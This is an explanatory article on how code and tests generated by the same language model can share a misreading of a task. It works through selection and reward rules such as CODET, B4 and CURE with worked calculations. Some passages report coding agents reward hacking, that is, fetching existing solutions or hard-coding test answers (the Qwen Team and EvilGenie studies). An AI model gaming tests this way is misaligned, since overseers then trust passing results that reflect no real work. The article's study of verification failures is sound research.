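# Correlated misreadings of a task by code and test generators from one model

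## Programs, tests and the assumption that their errors are independent

A large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary English. It can also write tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. Developers and AI laboratories use tests to judge programs that nobody has time to read, and one model often writes both the programs and the tests. If the model misreads the description, it can make the same mistake in both, and the incorrect program then passes.

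A task statement is the natural-language text that says what a program should do, such as "count the prices that are at most the limit". A program for this task takes a list of prices and a limit, and returns a number. A unit test for the program consists of an input, such as the prices [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 9, and an expected output, the result the test asserts for that input. All four prices are at most 9, so the expected output should be 4. The computer runs the program on the input, compares its output with the expected output, and reports a pass or a fail.

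### Where the expected output comes from

Checking a program's output against the expected output is mechanical, but knowing what output to expect is hard. Software testers call the source of the expected output the test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether false is the correct output for 1900, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The review lists seven sources of such knowledge: a written specification, the existing code, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, criteria that a person supplies, general signs of failure such as a crash, and the model's own knowledge. Two tests can look identical even if one is based on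 a specification and the other on a guess.

Running the code does not solve the problem, because it shows what a program does but not what it should do. If a tester records a faulty program's output as the expected output, the program will pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes this as a gap between intended and observed behaviour, and notes that any evaluation based on whether tests pass will reward tests that expect the wrong behaviour.

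Models are much better at writing inputs than expected outputs. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the task descriptions of seven benchmarks, and traced the cause of each faulty test by hand. On six of the benchmarks, wrong expected outputs accounted for 80 to 91 percent of the errors, and invalid inputs for the rest. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the expected outputs were right, using only inputs on which several independently submitted programs, all accepted by a benchmark, gave the same answer. The expected outputs of two models matched that answer on 28 to 59 percent of the inputs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Both models are small (7 and 9 billion parameters), so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026.

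Ground-truth tests don't rely on the model being trained. Their expected outputs come from a source trusted to reflect the intended reading of the task, such as a careful human author or a reference program. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 hand-written Python problems, has about eight such tests per problem. Good tests of this kind take a lot of work to write. A trusted program does not guarantee a good test, because it may return an answer for an input that the task statement rules out, and that answer can't be trusted as an expected output. Liang and colleagues had two doctoral students review inputs on which one accepted program ran but others failed or gave a different answer. The students jointly judged about 94 percent of those inputs invalid.

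### What model-written tests are for

Ground-truth tests are scarce, so researchers have used model-written tests instead, for example to choose among sampled programs. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sampled 100 programs for each HumanEval problem from a model and prompted the same model for tests. It then ran every program on every test and selected one by execution agreement, a score based on how many generated tests a program passes and how many other programs behave the same way. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the selected programs solved 65.8 percent of the problems, compared with 47.0 percent for programs picked at random.

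Model-written tests also filter training data. A model writes problems, solutions and tests, and only the solutions that pass go on to train another model. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, built sets of 70,000 such examples, generally with DeepSeek-V3 writing both the solutions and the tests. The tests were informative, since a model trained on solutions that passed scored 3 percentage points higher than one trained on failed solutions to the same problems. The study also warns of a closed loop, in which only solutions that the verifier can recognise are kept.

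Finally, tests can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Methods differ in where the expected outputs come from. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, have a model propose tests but recompute the expected outputs by running reference code. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests, but rewards the programs for passing ground-truth tests. The basic version of *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no ground-truth tests. It rewards a program for belonging to a group of programs and tests that agree with one another, so, as in CODET, nothing outside the model fixes the expected output.

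### Two readings of "at most"

A reading of a task statement is one specific behaviour that someone takes it to ask for. The intended reading of "count the prices that are at most the limit" includes prices equal to the limit. A model may instead read "at most" as "below", which in code means `<` in place of `<=`.

For the prices [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 9, the program with `<` leaves out both nines and returns 2. A ground-truth test expects 4, so the program fails. Suppose the model also writes the test and works out the expected output from the same wrong reading. This test expects 2, so the program passes, and a correct program fails because it returns 4. Such a wrong reading, which appears in both the generated program and the generated tests, is a shared misreading.

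| Prices | Limit | Output if "at most" includes the limit | Output if "at most" means "below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 9, 9] | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| [4, 7, 9, 9] | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| [4, 7] | 9 | 2 | 2 |

With the limit at 8, both programs return 2. The two readings agree because the list does not contain the limit, so no test on that input can distinguish them. A discriminating test is one whose input gives different outputs under two readings, and for this task it needs a list that contains the limit. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) make the same distinction between lists with and without the limit in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, where they planted this misreading in a model for a training experiment.

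But a discriminating input is not enough by itself. Suppose the model writes one test for each row of the table and takes "at most" to mean "below" throughout. The wrong program passes all three tests and the correct program passes two, so a score that counts passes ranks the wrong program first. More tests from the same source cannot close the gap, because each one either gives both programs the same result or favours the wrong one.

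Mistakes of this kind also occur without anyone planting them. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns true if all numbers in a list are below a threshold. In *CODET*, Chen and colleagues sampled programs for this problem from an OpenAI model, and 30 of them wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, the opposite of the error above. Those programs passed 226 of the model's own tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218, so at least eight tests accepted the wrong programs and rejected the correct ones. CODET still chose a correct program, but only because its score also took into account that more programs behaved correctly.

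### Other ways a wrong program can pass

A wrong program that the tests accept is a false positive. Tests also reject correct programs. Gureja and colleagues arranged a human review in which 49 percent of the solutions that had failed model-written tests passed tests written by junior experts. False positives are the more relevant error here. In selection, a false positive gives the user a wrong program, and in filtering it adds one to the training data. In reinforcement learning the effect is worse, because the reward strengthens the behaviour that produced the error.

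Many false positives occur because the tests miss the input on which the program fails, not because of a shared misreading. If every test for the price task uses a list that doesn't include the limit, the program with `<` passes even though every expected output is right. Zhang and colleagues say that such sparse testing is a common reason why faulty code earns a reward, and it may well be the most frequent cause. In the same human review, experts judged 21 percent of the model-written tests correct and complete, and 53.6 percent correct but incomplete. Gureja and colleagues conclude from this that false positives come mainly from gaps in coverage. That is reasonable for their data, which came from a strong model working on Python problems, but a sizeable minority of the tests were wrong in some other way, and some of those may rest on misreadings.

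A program can also pass because the model games the tests. For the price task, a crude program of this kind would return 4 if the input is [4, 7, 9, 9] with limit 9, and nonsense otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats such behaviour, known as reward hacking, as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives result from deficient tests, whereas in reward hacking the model actively exploits a leak or a loophole. The team reviewed records of a coding agent, a model that works through a task by running commands, as it repaired real software. In 4.3 percent of the runs, the agent fetched parts of an existing solution. Those runs passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs.

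These cases differ in how a correct program would score on the same tests. If the tests cover too little, the correct program passes along with the wrong one, and one well-chosen ground-truth test would separate them. An agent that games the tests can also pass ground-truth tests, particularly if it can see or alter them, but the record of how it reached its answer may show the gaming. If the code and tests share a misreading, the correct program scores lower than the wrong one, and inspecting the wrong program reveals no trick because it is a straightforward implementation of the wrong task.

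### The independence assumption

Methods that treat agreement between programs and tests as evidence of correctness depend on shared misreadings being uncommon. The usual justification is an assumption that errors in programs and tests are independent, so a wrong program should rarely pass a wrong test.

*CODET* (Chen and colleagues) assumes that the programs and the tests are independent random samples from the model, given the problem. It also assumes that incorrect programs are diverse, so two of them will very seldom behave alike by chance. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later method for selecting programs, spells out the consequence for tests. A wrong test requires some particular flawed behaviour, and a wrong program has to match that flaw "accidentally" to pass.

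The assumption of independence holds for many errors. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error and writes a test that expects 5 for the prices [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 9. The list has only four prices, so hardly any program, right or wrong, will return 5. The test rejects nearly every program and gives no wrong program an advantage.

Misreadings can violate CODET's diversity assumption even when every sample is drawn separately. Suppose that a model takes "at most" to mean "below" in three samples out of ten, whether it is writing a program or a test. Separate draws are independent, as CODET's first assumption requires. Yet any program with the misreading will pass any test with the misreading, because the misreading leads to only one wrong behaviour.

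Measurements in *B4* support the assumption. The paper examined programs and tests that five models generated for HumanEval, using ground-truth solutions to identify the wrong ones. For most problems, the probability that a wrong program passed a wrong test was close to zero. Its simulations used 10 percent as a typical value, based on the output of a model called CodeGen, compared with 40 percent for a wrong program passing a correct test. However, the probability of passing a wrong test is averaged over all the wrong tests for a problem. If many of those tests contain arithmetic slips, the average can be low even when a few tests share a misreading with many of the programs. The paper acknowledges that the probability can rise when models misinterpret a problem, because incorrect tests may then match what the incorrect programs do, but it argues that the benefits of the assumption significantly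 outweigh this limitation. That may be true on average over a benchmark, but an average benefit offers little protection on the tasks that a model tends to misread.

Fan and colleagues use the same assumption in training. One of ZeroCoder's selection rules, taken from *B4*, is based on the belief that incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests. They justify training one model in both roles by arguing that writing programs and writing tests rely on a "shared understanding" of the problem. These two ideas are reasonably compatible when that understanding is correct. If it is wrong, the program and the test have a common cause for their errors, so there is little reason to expect a wrong program to fail a wrong test.

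## How agreement between programs and tests can select the wrong reading

The models in the 2022 *CODET* experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use the paper's scoring rule. The rule is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the calculation shows where a shared misreading affects the score and how common the misreading must be for the rule to select a program based on it.

### How CODET scores a program

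Chen and colleagues first removed all worked examples from the task statement so that the model could not copy real tests. To get tests, they gave the model the statement with an empty function body, a comment asking it to check the function, and the opening of an assertion for it to complete. They sampled 100 completions for each HumanEval problem and kept up to five tests from each, for at most 500 tests per problem. OpenAI's code-cushman-001 produced about 411 per problem.

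CODET runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group S receives the score

f(S) = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

CODET returns any program from the group with the highest score. In one example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and a third program passes four. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CODET returns one of the pair even though the third program passed more tests.

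The product makes sense under CODET's two assumptions, that the model samples programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. A large group of programs that passes many tests is then probably correct, because so many wrong programs and tests would seldom agree by chance. But the formula contains only two counts, and both depend on how one model read the task statement.

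Using both counts helps. With code-davinci-002, ranking groups by the number of programs alone solved 55.9 percent of HumanEval, ranking by tests alone solved 58.4 percent, and the combined score solved 65.8 percent. With the weaker code-cushman-001, ranking by tests alone solved only 29.9 percent, less than the 33.5 percent the model solved with a single program and no selection. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs rather than the raw count, because they considered passing more tests better evidence than having more programs that behave alike.

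### Problems on which CODET chose wrongly

On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CODET ranked another group of programs first. Chen and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed 20 percent to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, corner cases the tests didn't cover and missing import statements. They attributed the rest, about 42 problems or a quarter of the benchmark, to the model's failure to understand the description.

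One of the ambiguous problems asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The intended reading adds the first and last values, but the wrong programs add every value in the list. For [1, 3, 2], the first and last values add up to 3, which is odd, so the correct output is [1, 2, 3]. All three values add up to 6, which is even, so the wrong programs return [3, 2, 1]. For [1, 4, 2], both sums are odd, so both readings give the same output. The readings agree whenever the values between the first and last add up to an even number, which is the case for many inputs.

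The group with the wrong reading had 4 programs that passed 138 tests, and the group with the right reading had 3 programs that passed 158. Multiplying programs by tests gives the wrong group the higher score, 552 to 474. The experiments used the square root of the number of programs, and the wrong group still wins, by 276 to 274. The right group passed 20 more tests, but the wrong group's one extra program outweighed them. The wrong reading won with only 4 of the model's 100 programs because most of the others fell into separate groups.

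The table gives this case and four others that Chen and colleagues describe, with the scores worked out from their group sizes.

| Task | What the wrong programs do | Wrong group, programs × tests | Right group, programs × tests | Group that CODET chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by whether first plus last value is odd or even | Add up all the values | 4 × 138 = 552 | 3 × 158 = 474 | Wrong |
| Find the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers | Restart the running sum at the wrong points | 16 × 102 = 1,632 | 7 × 96 = 672 | Wrong |
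| Decide whether a string's length is a prime number | Treat 1 as prime | 20 × 205 = 4,100 | 9 × 222 = 1,998 | Wrong |
| Remove the vowels from a text | Leave the upper-case vowels in | 41 × 147 = 6,027 | 31 × 170 = 5,270 | Right |
| Decide whether a bank balance ever falls below zero | Look for any withdrawal | 6 × 255 = 1,530 | 79 × 248 = 19,592 | Right |

In the vowel task, CODET chose correctly only because its formula uses a square root. The plain product would have selected the wrong group, but the square root reverses the order, 947 to 941. In the bank task, the wrong programs passed more tests than the correct ones, and CODET avoided an error only because so many programs were correct.

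Both counts were higher for the wrong group in the task about the smallest sum. For the list [−1, −2, −3], the correct answer is −6, the sum of the whole list, but the wrong program returns −3. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the most common kind of failure, in which the model misunderstands the task and writes more wrong programs and more wrong tests from that same misunderstanding. That may be right, but the wrong program closely resembles the standard method for finding the *largest* sum, with only the last comparison reversed, so a slip in adapting that method would explain the program about as well. Either way, the wrong programs passed at least six tests that the correct ones failed.

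Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if at least one generated program passes it and the benchmark's reference program does not. The test from the previous section that expects 5 from a list of four prices is wrong but probably not toxic. A test that shares a misreading with a generated program is toxic, since that program passes it. The definition also covers wrong tests that a program passes by accident, so a count of toxic tests overstates the number of shared misreadings. Models that wrote more accurate tests also wrote fewer toxic ones. When Chen and colleagues gave four weaker models tests written by code-davinci-002, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose by 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points for the two OpenAI models and by 6.2 and 11 points for the other two. They did not check how much of this gain came from fewer misreadings rather than fewer errors of other kinds.

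The 42 problems are therefore not a count of shared misreadings. The label "failure to understand" is broad, one group of researchers applied it by hand, and the model was weak even by 2022 standards. Removing the examples also made the task harder than usual. With the examples restored, the share of problems that CODET solved with code-cushman-001 rose from 44.5 to 58.6 percent, while the score for a single program fell slightly, from 33.5 to 31.7 percent. The gain came from much more accurate selection, because the model could now reuse real tests from the statement.

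### Two readings competing for the score

Shared misreadings can arise without training that rewards agreement, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out for coding agents. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers, not measurements, to show how common a misreading has to be before CODET selects it.

Suppose a task has one right reading and one wrong reading. Every program implements one of them with no other mistakes, and every test expects the output that one of them gives. A share a of the programs and a share b of the tests hold the wrong reading. Suppose also that every test is discriminating. With N programs and M tests, the wrong group has aN programs that pass bM tests, and the right group has (1 − a)N programs that pass (1 − b)M tests. The wrong group gets the higher score when

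ab > (1 − a)(1 − b).

The right-hand side equals 1 − a − b + ab. Subtracting ab from both sides and rearranging gives a + b > 1. If the model misreads the task in 60 percent of its programs and 30 percent of its tests, the shares add up to 0.9, so the right group wins. With 100 programs and 100 tests, the wrong group scores 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the right group scores 40 × 70 = 2,800.

In practice, many tests do not distinguish the right reading from the wrong one, such as those in the price task whose lists leave out the limit. Suppose only 10 of the 100 tests do, with a still 0.6 and b, the share of wrong readings among those ten, still 0.3. Both groups pass the other 90 tests. Of the ten, the wrong group passes 3 and the right group passes 7.

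| | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | 60 | 90 + 3 = 93 | 5,580 |
| Right reading | 40 | 90 + 7 = 97 | 3,880 |

The wrong group now wins by a wide margin, although most of the discriminating tests are right. The 90 shared tests don't indicate which reading is correct, but they bring the two test counts so close together that the number of programs determines the winner. The wrong group still wins, by about 720 to 613, if the score uses the square root of the number of programs.

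More generally, if a share d of the tests discriminates, the wrong group wins under the plain product when a is greater than (1 − db)/(2 − d). For d = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the threshold is about 51 percent of the programs. Even if all ten discriminating tests out of 100 are right, 53 wrong programs out of 100 are enough, because 53 × 90 = 4,770 and 47 × 100 = 4,700. CODET therefore comes close to a majority vote among the programs when few tests discriminate. Real samples also contain programs with other mistakes, and these form additional groups. The wrong group then only has to outscore the right group, so it can win with far less than half of the programs, as the sorting task showed.

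Sampling more programs does not help in such a case. In *B4*, Chen and colleagues keep the tests fixed and let the number of programs grow. They compare a wrong group with the correct one by multiplying each group's expected share of programs by the number of tests it passes. As the number of programs grows, CODET's probability of error approaches 0 if the wrong group's product is smaller and 1 if it is larger. In the illustration, the wrong group's product is 0.6 × 93 = 55.8 and the correct group's is 0.4 × 97 = 38.8, so a larger sample makes the wrong choice more likely.

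The proof in *B4* assumes that whether a program passes a test depends only on whether the program and the test are each correct. Shared misreadings break this assumption and make a large group of wrong programs that agree with each other more likely than the assumption implies. *B4* acknowledges that wrong programs with similar errors may pass and fail the same tests, and leaves this problem to future research.

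Some recent methods have the same weakness. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CODET's agreement rule to decide which generated tests are valid, and discards the others. It treats the generated code and tests as independent evidence. If such a method kept only the tests that the winning group passes, it would keep the three wrong discriminating tests in the illustration and discard the seven right ones. The user would be left with tests that all support the misreading.

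*UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects programs for a model's own further training by finding the largest group of programs with the same test results, on the principle that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". Its guarantee assumes that two wrong programs give the same output on a single test with probability at most p, where p is below 1. With n programs and T tests, agreement between wrong programs adds n² × p^T to the error bound. For 100 programs, 100 tests and p = 0.5, this term is practically zero. But two programs with the same misreading give the same output on every test, so p is 1 for that pair, the term becomes 10,000, and the bound guarantees nothing.

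Changing the selection rule does not add the missing information about which reading is correct. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) shows that several well-known rules, including the largest group and the most tests passed, all select the program with the highest estimated probability of being correct, though they compute the estimate differently. Some estimates are better than others, but if all the programs and tests come from one model, most estimates will be high for programs that follow a reading the model produces much more often than others.

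### Why more tests can make the error more certain

In the illustration with ten discriminating tests, a rule that ignored the number of programs and counted only passed tests would have chosen correctly, by 97 to 93. This simpler rule is also widely used. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* presents a training method called CURE and proves a theorem about when the count can be trusted.

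The theorem compares one correct program with one wrong program on m generated tests. It uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The first digit in p_01 and p_00 refers to the program and the second to the test. A 0 means wrong and a 1 means correct. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

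On each test, the correct program can gain a point on the wrong program, lose a point to it, or tie. It gains a point if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which happens with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. In all other cases the two programs get the same result. The average gain per test is therefore

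μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

As the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. In that case, the probability is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), so a larger μ requires fewer tests. The probability approaches 0 if μ is negative and one half if μ is zero.

Suppose that only 30 percent of the tests are correct (p_u = 0.3) and that the wrong program fails all the correct ones (p_01 = 0). If the wrong tests contain unrelated errors, the wrong program will rarely pass them. With p_00 = 0.05, μ is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.265, so the count favors the correct program even though most of the tests are wrong. If all the wrong tests share the wrong program's misreading, that program passes all of them, so p_00 = 1 and μ is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The count then favors the wrong program, although the share of correct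 tests is the same. The table shows the probability that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one.

| Number of tests | Unrelated slips (p_00 = 0.05) | Shared misreading (p_00 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | About 0.001% |

The two cases look the same with a single test. As tests are added, luck matters less and the average gain per test, μ, matters more. Adding tests therefore helps when μ favours the correct program, but when μ favours the wrong one, the correct program can win only by luck, and each further test makes that less likely. The misreading need not account for every wrong test, because with these values of p_u and p_01, μ turns negative once the wrong program passes more than about 43 percent of them.

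The CURE paper justifies counting passed tests on the ground that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs. It adds that this can fail if few of the generated tests are correct, "under ambiguous problem formulations, or in binary output tasks". An ambiguous statement can lead many programs and tests to the same wrong reading. In a binary task, where a function can return only true or false, a wrong test must expect the only wrong answer, so any program that makes a mistake on that input passes the test. p_00 can therefore be high in binary tasks without any shared misreading.

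Measured averages look much better than the bad case in the table. After training with CURE's own reward, p_01 was 36.5 percent and p_00 was 9.1 percent, so μ is positive as long as at least about one test in eight is correct. But the theorem applies to one task at a time, and errors are unevenly spread across tasks. *PaT* (2026) generated an average of 6.7 tests per HumanEval problem with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found no wrong tests on 63.4 percent of the problems. The average p_00 can be low even if p_00 is close to 1 on a few tasks, and on those tasks μ can be negative.

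*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the same counting rule under a stricter condition. For every wrong program, the share of tests that the correct program passes and the wrong one fails must exceed the share of tests with wrong expected outputs. In CURE's symbols, this is p_u(1 − p_01) > 1 − p_u, or μ > 0 with p_00 set to 1. The guarantee therefore holds even if every wrong test shares the same misreading, but it requires more than half of the tests to be correct. At p_u = 0.3 the condition fails, even where the errors are unrelated and counting would work well.

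### How much current systems lose in selection

Agreement is still a useful signal on average. Xu and colleagues applied CODET's pipeline to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, before training it further themselves. Selecting programs with the model's own tests raised its score from 28.6 to 43.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 14.4 to 18.7 percent on a second set, TACO.

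Models pass their own tests much more easily than ground-truth tests. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared two kinds of generated test. When the model chose random inputs and the researchers took the expected outputs from trusted solutions, accuracy exceeded accuracy on the ground-truth tests by up to 5 percent. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, the excess was up to 40 percent. On some problems that a model failed entirely, its programs still passed all of its own tests. The paper attributes this to the tests missing edge cases and staying within the model's own understanding. The gap between 5 and 40 percent suggests that the source of the expected outputs matters a great deal, but the model also chose its inputs differently in the two conditions, which may account for some of the gap.

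*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates losses caused by CODET's rule from losses caused by the tests. It compares how often CODET picks a correct program with how often the best possible rule could pick one from the same pattern of passes and failures, and with the share of tasks for which the model wrote at least one correct program.

| Benchmark | CODET | Best possible choice from the same test results | Tasks with a correct program |
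|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

CODET's rule can select programs that share a misreading even when some test distinguishes the misreading from the right reading. The right and wrong programs then pass different sets of tests, so a perfect selector could still pick the right group. These losses are part of the gap of 4 to 8 percentage points between the first and second columns. The gap is a rough upper limit on them because it also includes errors of CODET's rule that have nothing to do with misreadings. If no test distinguishes the two readings, the right and wrong programs pass the same tests, and the loss is part of the gap between the second and third columns. This gap is widest on BigCodeBench, at 18.6 points, where correct and incorrect programs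 often behave identically on the generated tests.

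## Ambiguous task statements and the conventions models fall back on

Gaps in the task statement are a more likely source of shared misreadings than careless slips, which differ from one sample to the next and so seldom lead many programs and tests to the same wrong behaviour. A program has to do something even where the statement doesn't specify what, and a model tends to fill the same gap with the same convention whether it is writing a program or a test.

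### Choices that task statements leave open

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call a statement ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible readings give different outputs on at least one input. A test must use such an input to distinguish the two readings. The table shows the usual choices, with one invented example of each.

| Choice | Statement and input | Possible results |
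|---|---|---|
| Inclusive or exclusive bounds | "Count the whole numbers between 2 and 5" | 4 or 2 |
| Counting from 0 or from 1 | "Return item 2 of [10, 20, 30]" | 30 or 20 |
| Ties | "Return the player with the highest score", where Ana and Ben both have 5 | Ana, Ben or both |
| Rounding | "Round 2.5 to a whole number" | 3 or 2 |
| Empty input | "Return the largest number in the list", for an empty list | An error or a special value |
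| Output order | "Return the distinct values in [3, 1, 3, 2]" | [3, 1, 2] or [1, 2, 3] |
| Output format | "Print the results 4 and 7" | One line or two |

Some gaps in a task statement involve inputs that its writer probably never considered. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. Two reasonable programs agree for a radius of 3.5, but for a radius of −2, one raises an error and the other returns −33.51. Mitsui does not regard such gaps as defects, because a statement that settled every such question would already be the program.

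A task's wording can also allow more than one reading. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the task is to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program may drop every number that repeats and return [1, 3, 5], or keep one copy of each and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Another task is to sort a list and return the unique elements "in it", where "it" may be the sorted list or the original.

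### What "wrong" means

A program that fails a test may be wrong in quite different senses, depending on the statement.

If a task statement is clear, a wrong program contradicts it. In the price task, a careful reader can tell without asking the author that "at most" includes the limit.

Other statements are ambiguous, but the intent behind them can be recovered. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that says to output "the square of A + B". For A = 2 and B = 3, the answer is 25 if the whole sum is squared and 7 if only A is. The problem's author meant one of these, and a worked example or the answer to a clarifying question would reveal which. For such statements, a program is wrong if it departs from the author's intent, even if it fits the words.

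An open statement gives no way to tell which convention is right. Mitsui's benchmark consists of cases where a practitioner might choose either convention, and neither is wrong until a person picks one. In most benchmarks, the hidden tests fix a convention because a test needs an expected output. A program then counts as wrong only because it differs from that convention. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a problem in which the program must return the maximum value in a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the expected output was the largest integer. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a more extreme case from real software, in which the tests require the literal text "0-0-0" although it doesn't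 appear in the task description.

When a task statement is ambiguous, agreement between a program and its tests is weak evidence of what the user wants. If a statement asks for the largest number without saying whether non-integers count, and a model's program and tests both include them, their agreement reflects the model's habit. If another program passes the benchmark's hidden tests because it considers only integers, that agreement reflects a choice by whoever wrote the benchmark. A study that counts every disagreement with the hidden tests as a misreading will therefore overstate how often models misread.

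When auditing coding benchmarks in *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a reference program does everything the prompt requires and also makes incidental choices that the prompt leaves open. They therefore fault a submission only if it breaks a requirement of the prompt. They acknowledge that the boundary between requirements and incidental choices is not always sharp, because some requirements depend on background knowledge that the prompt doesn't state.

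### Tests that reject valid answers

Sometimes the statement explicitly allows many answers, but the test accepts only one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examined 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and found nine whose tests reject valid answers or contradict the statement.

In one of the nine problems, the input is a number N, and the program must print any pair of positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, the choice M = 1 works with every A, because every whole number is a multiple of 1. The test accepts only A = 20250126 and M = 1, and a correct program has practically no chance of printing that value of A unless it copies it from the test. In another problem, a test's expected answer for the input 27 is "3 0", although the statement requires positive integers.

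Contest websites handle problems with many valid answers by running a special judge, a program that checks whether an answer meets the problem's conditions. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded all such problems from its evaluation because comparing answers with a single reference output is inadequate for them.

Gabor and colleagues gave their problems to three commercial coding agents that could see most of the tests. The agents hard-coded test answers on four, three and two of the nine defective problems, respectively. No agent did so more than three times on the other 145. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a higher rate on defective problems makes sense, since hard-coding was sometimes the only practical way to pass. Even ground-truth tests don't measure correctness properly if they accept only one of several valid outputs.

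### Why samples settle on one reading

A language model writes a program one token at a time, sampling each token from probabilities it learned in training. A single token, such as `<` or `<=`, often settles a choice that the task statement left open. If the model's training code usually pairs a phrase with a particular convention, that convention will have a high probability in every sample. The model draws on the same associations when it writes tests. This account is plausible but not established, and Richter and Papadakis leave the causes to further research.

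Richter and Papadakis measured how often sampled programs all behave the same way. Their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and included MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, with statements that *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled ten programs for each statement and compared their outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. All ten programs behaved identically on 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of defect. With 25 samples, the range was 24 to 62 percent.

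Average disagreement between samples increased when the task statements were defective, by a factor of 2.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the average combines tasks on which the samples differ widely with tasks on which they all agree.

Agreement was often on the wrong behaviour. The table shows how often all the samples behaved alike and none was correct.

| Benchmark | Tasks on which all ten programs agreed and were wrong |
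|---|---|
| HumanEval+, original statements | About 3% |
| MBPP+, original statements | 10–16% |
| LiveCodeBench, original statements | 18–32% |
| MBPP+, defective statements | 23–55% |

These rates include any mistake that all ten programs make, not only shared misreadings. Richter and Papadakis attribute the high LiveCodeBench figures partly to the difficulty of the problems. The rates also include arbitrary conventions, such as the tests that consider only integers. They leave out misreadings that appear in most samples but not all, though programs with such a misreading can still get the highest CODET score.

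Ten identical programs also don't show that the model never produces another reading. If a model takes its default reading 95 percent of the time, ten samples will all follow it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Richter and Papadakis use a standard bound for this. To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that all other behaviours together have a probability of at most ε, one needs

k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

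identical samples. For 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), ten samples only bring ε down to about 26 percent. Getting it to 1 percent takes about 300. Making the sampling more random helps a little. With GPT-4.1-mini, raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the share of MBPP+ tasks with ten identical wrong programs from 15.1 to 10.3 percent.

### Defaults are not limits of ability

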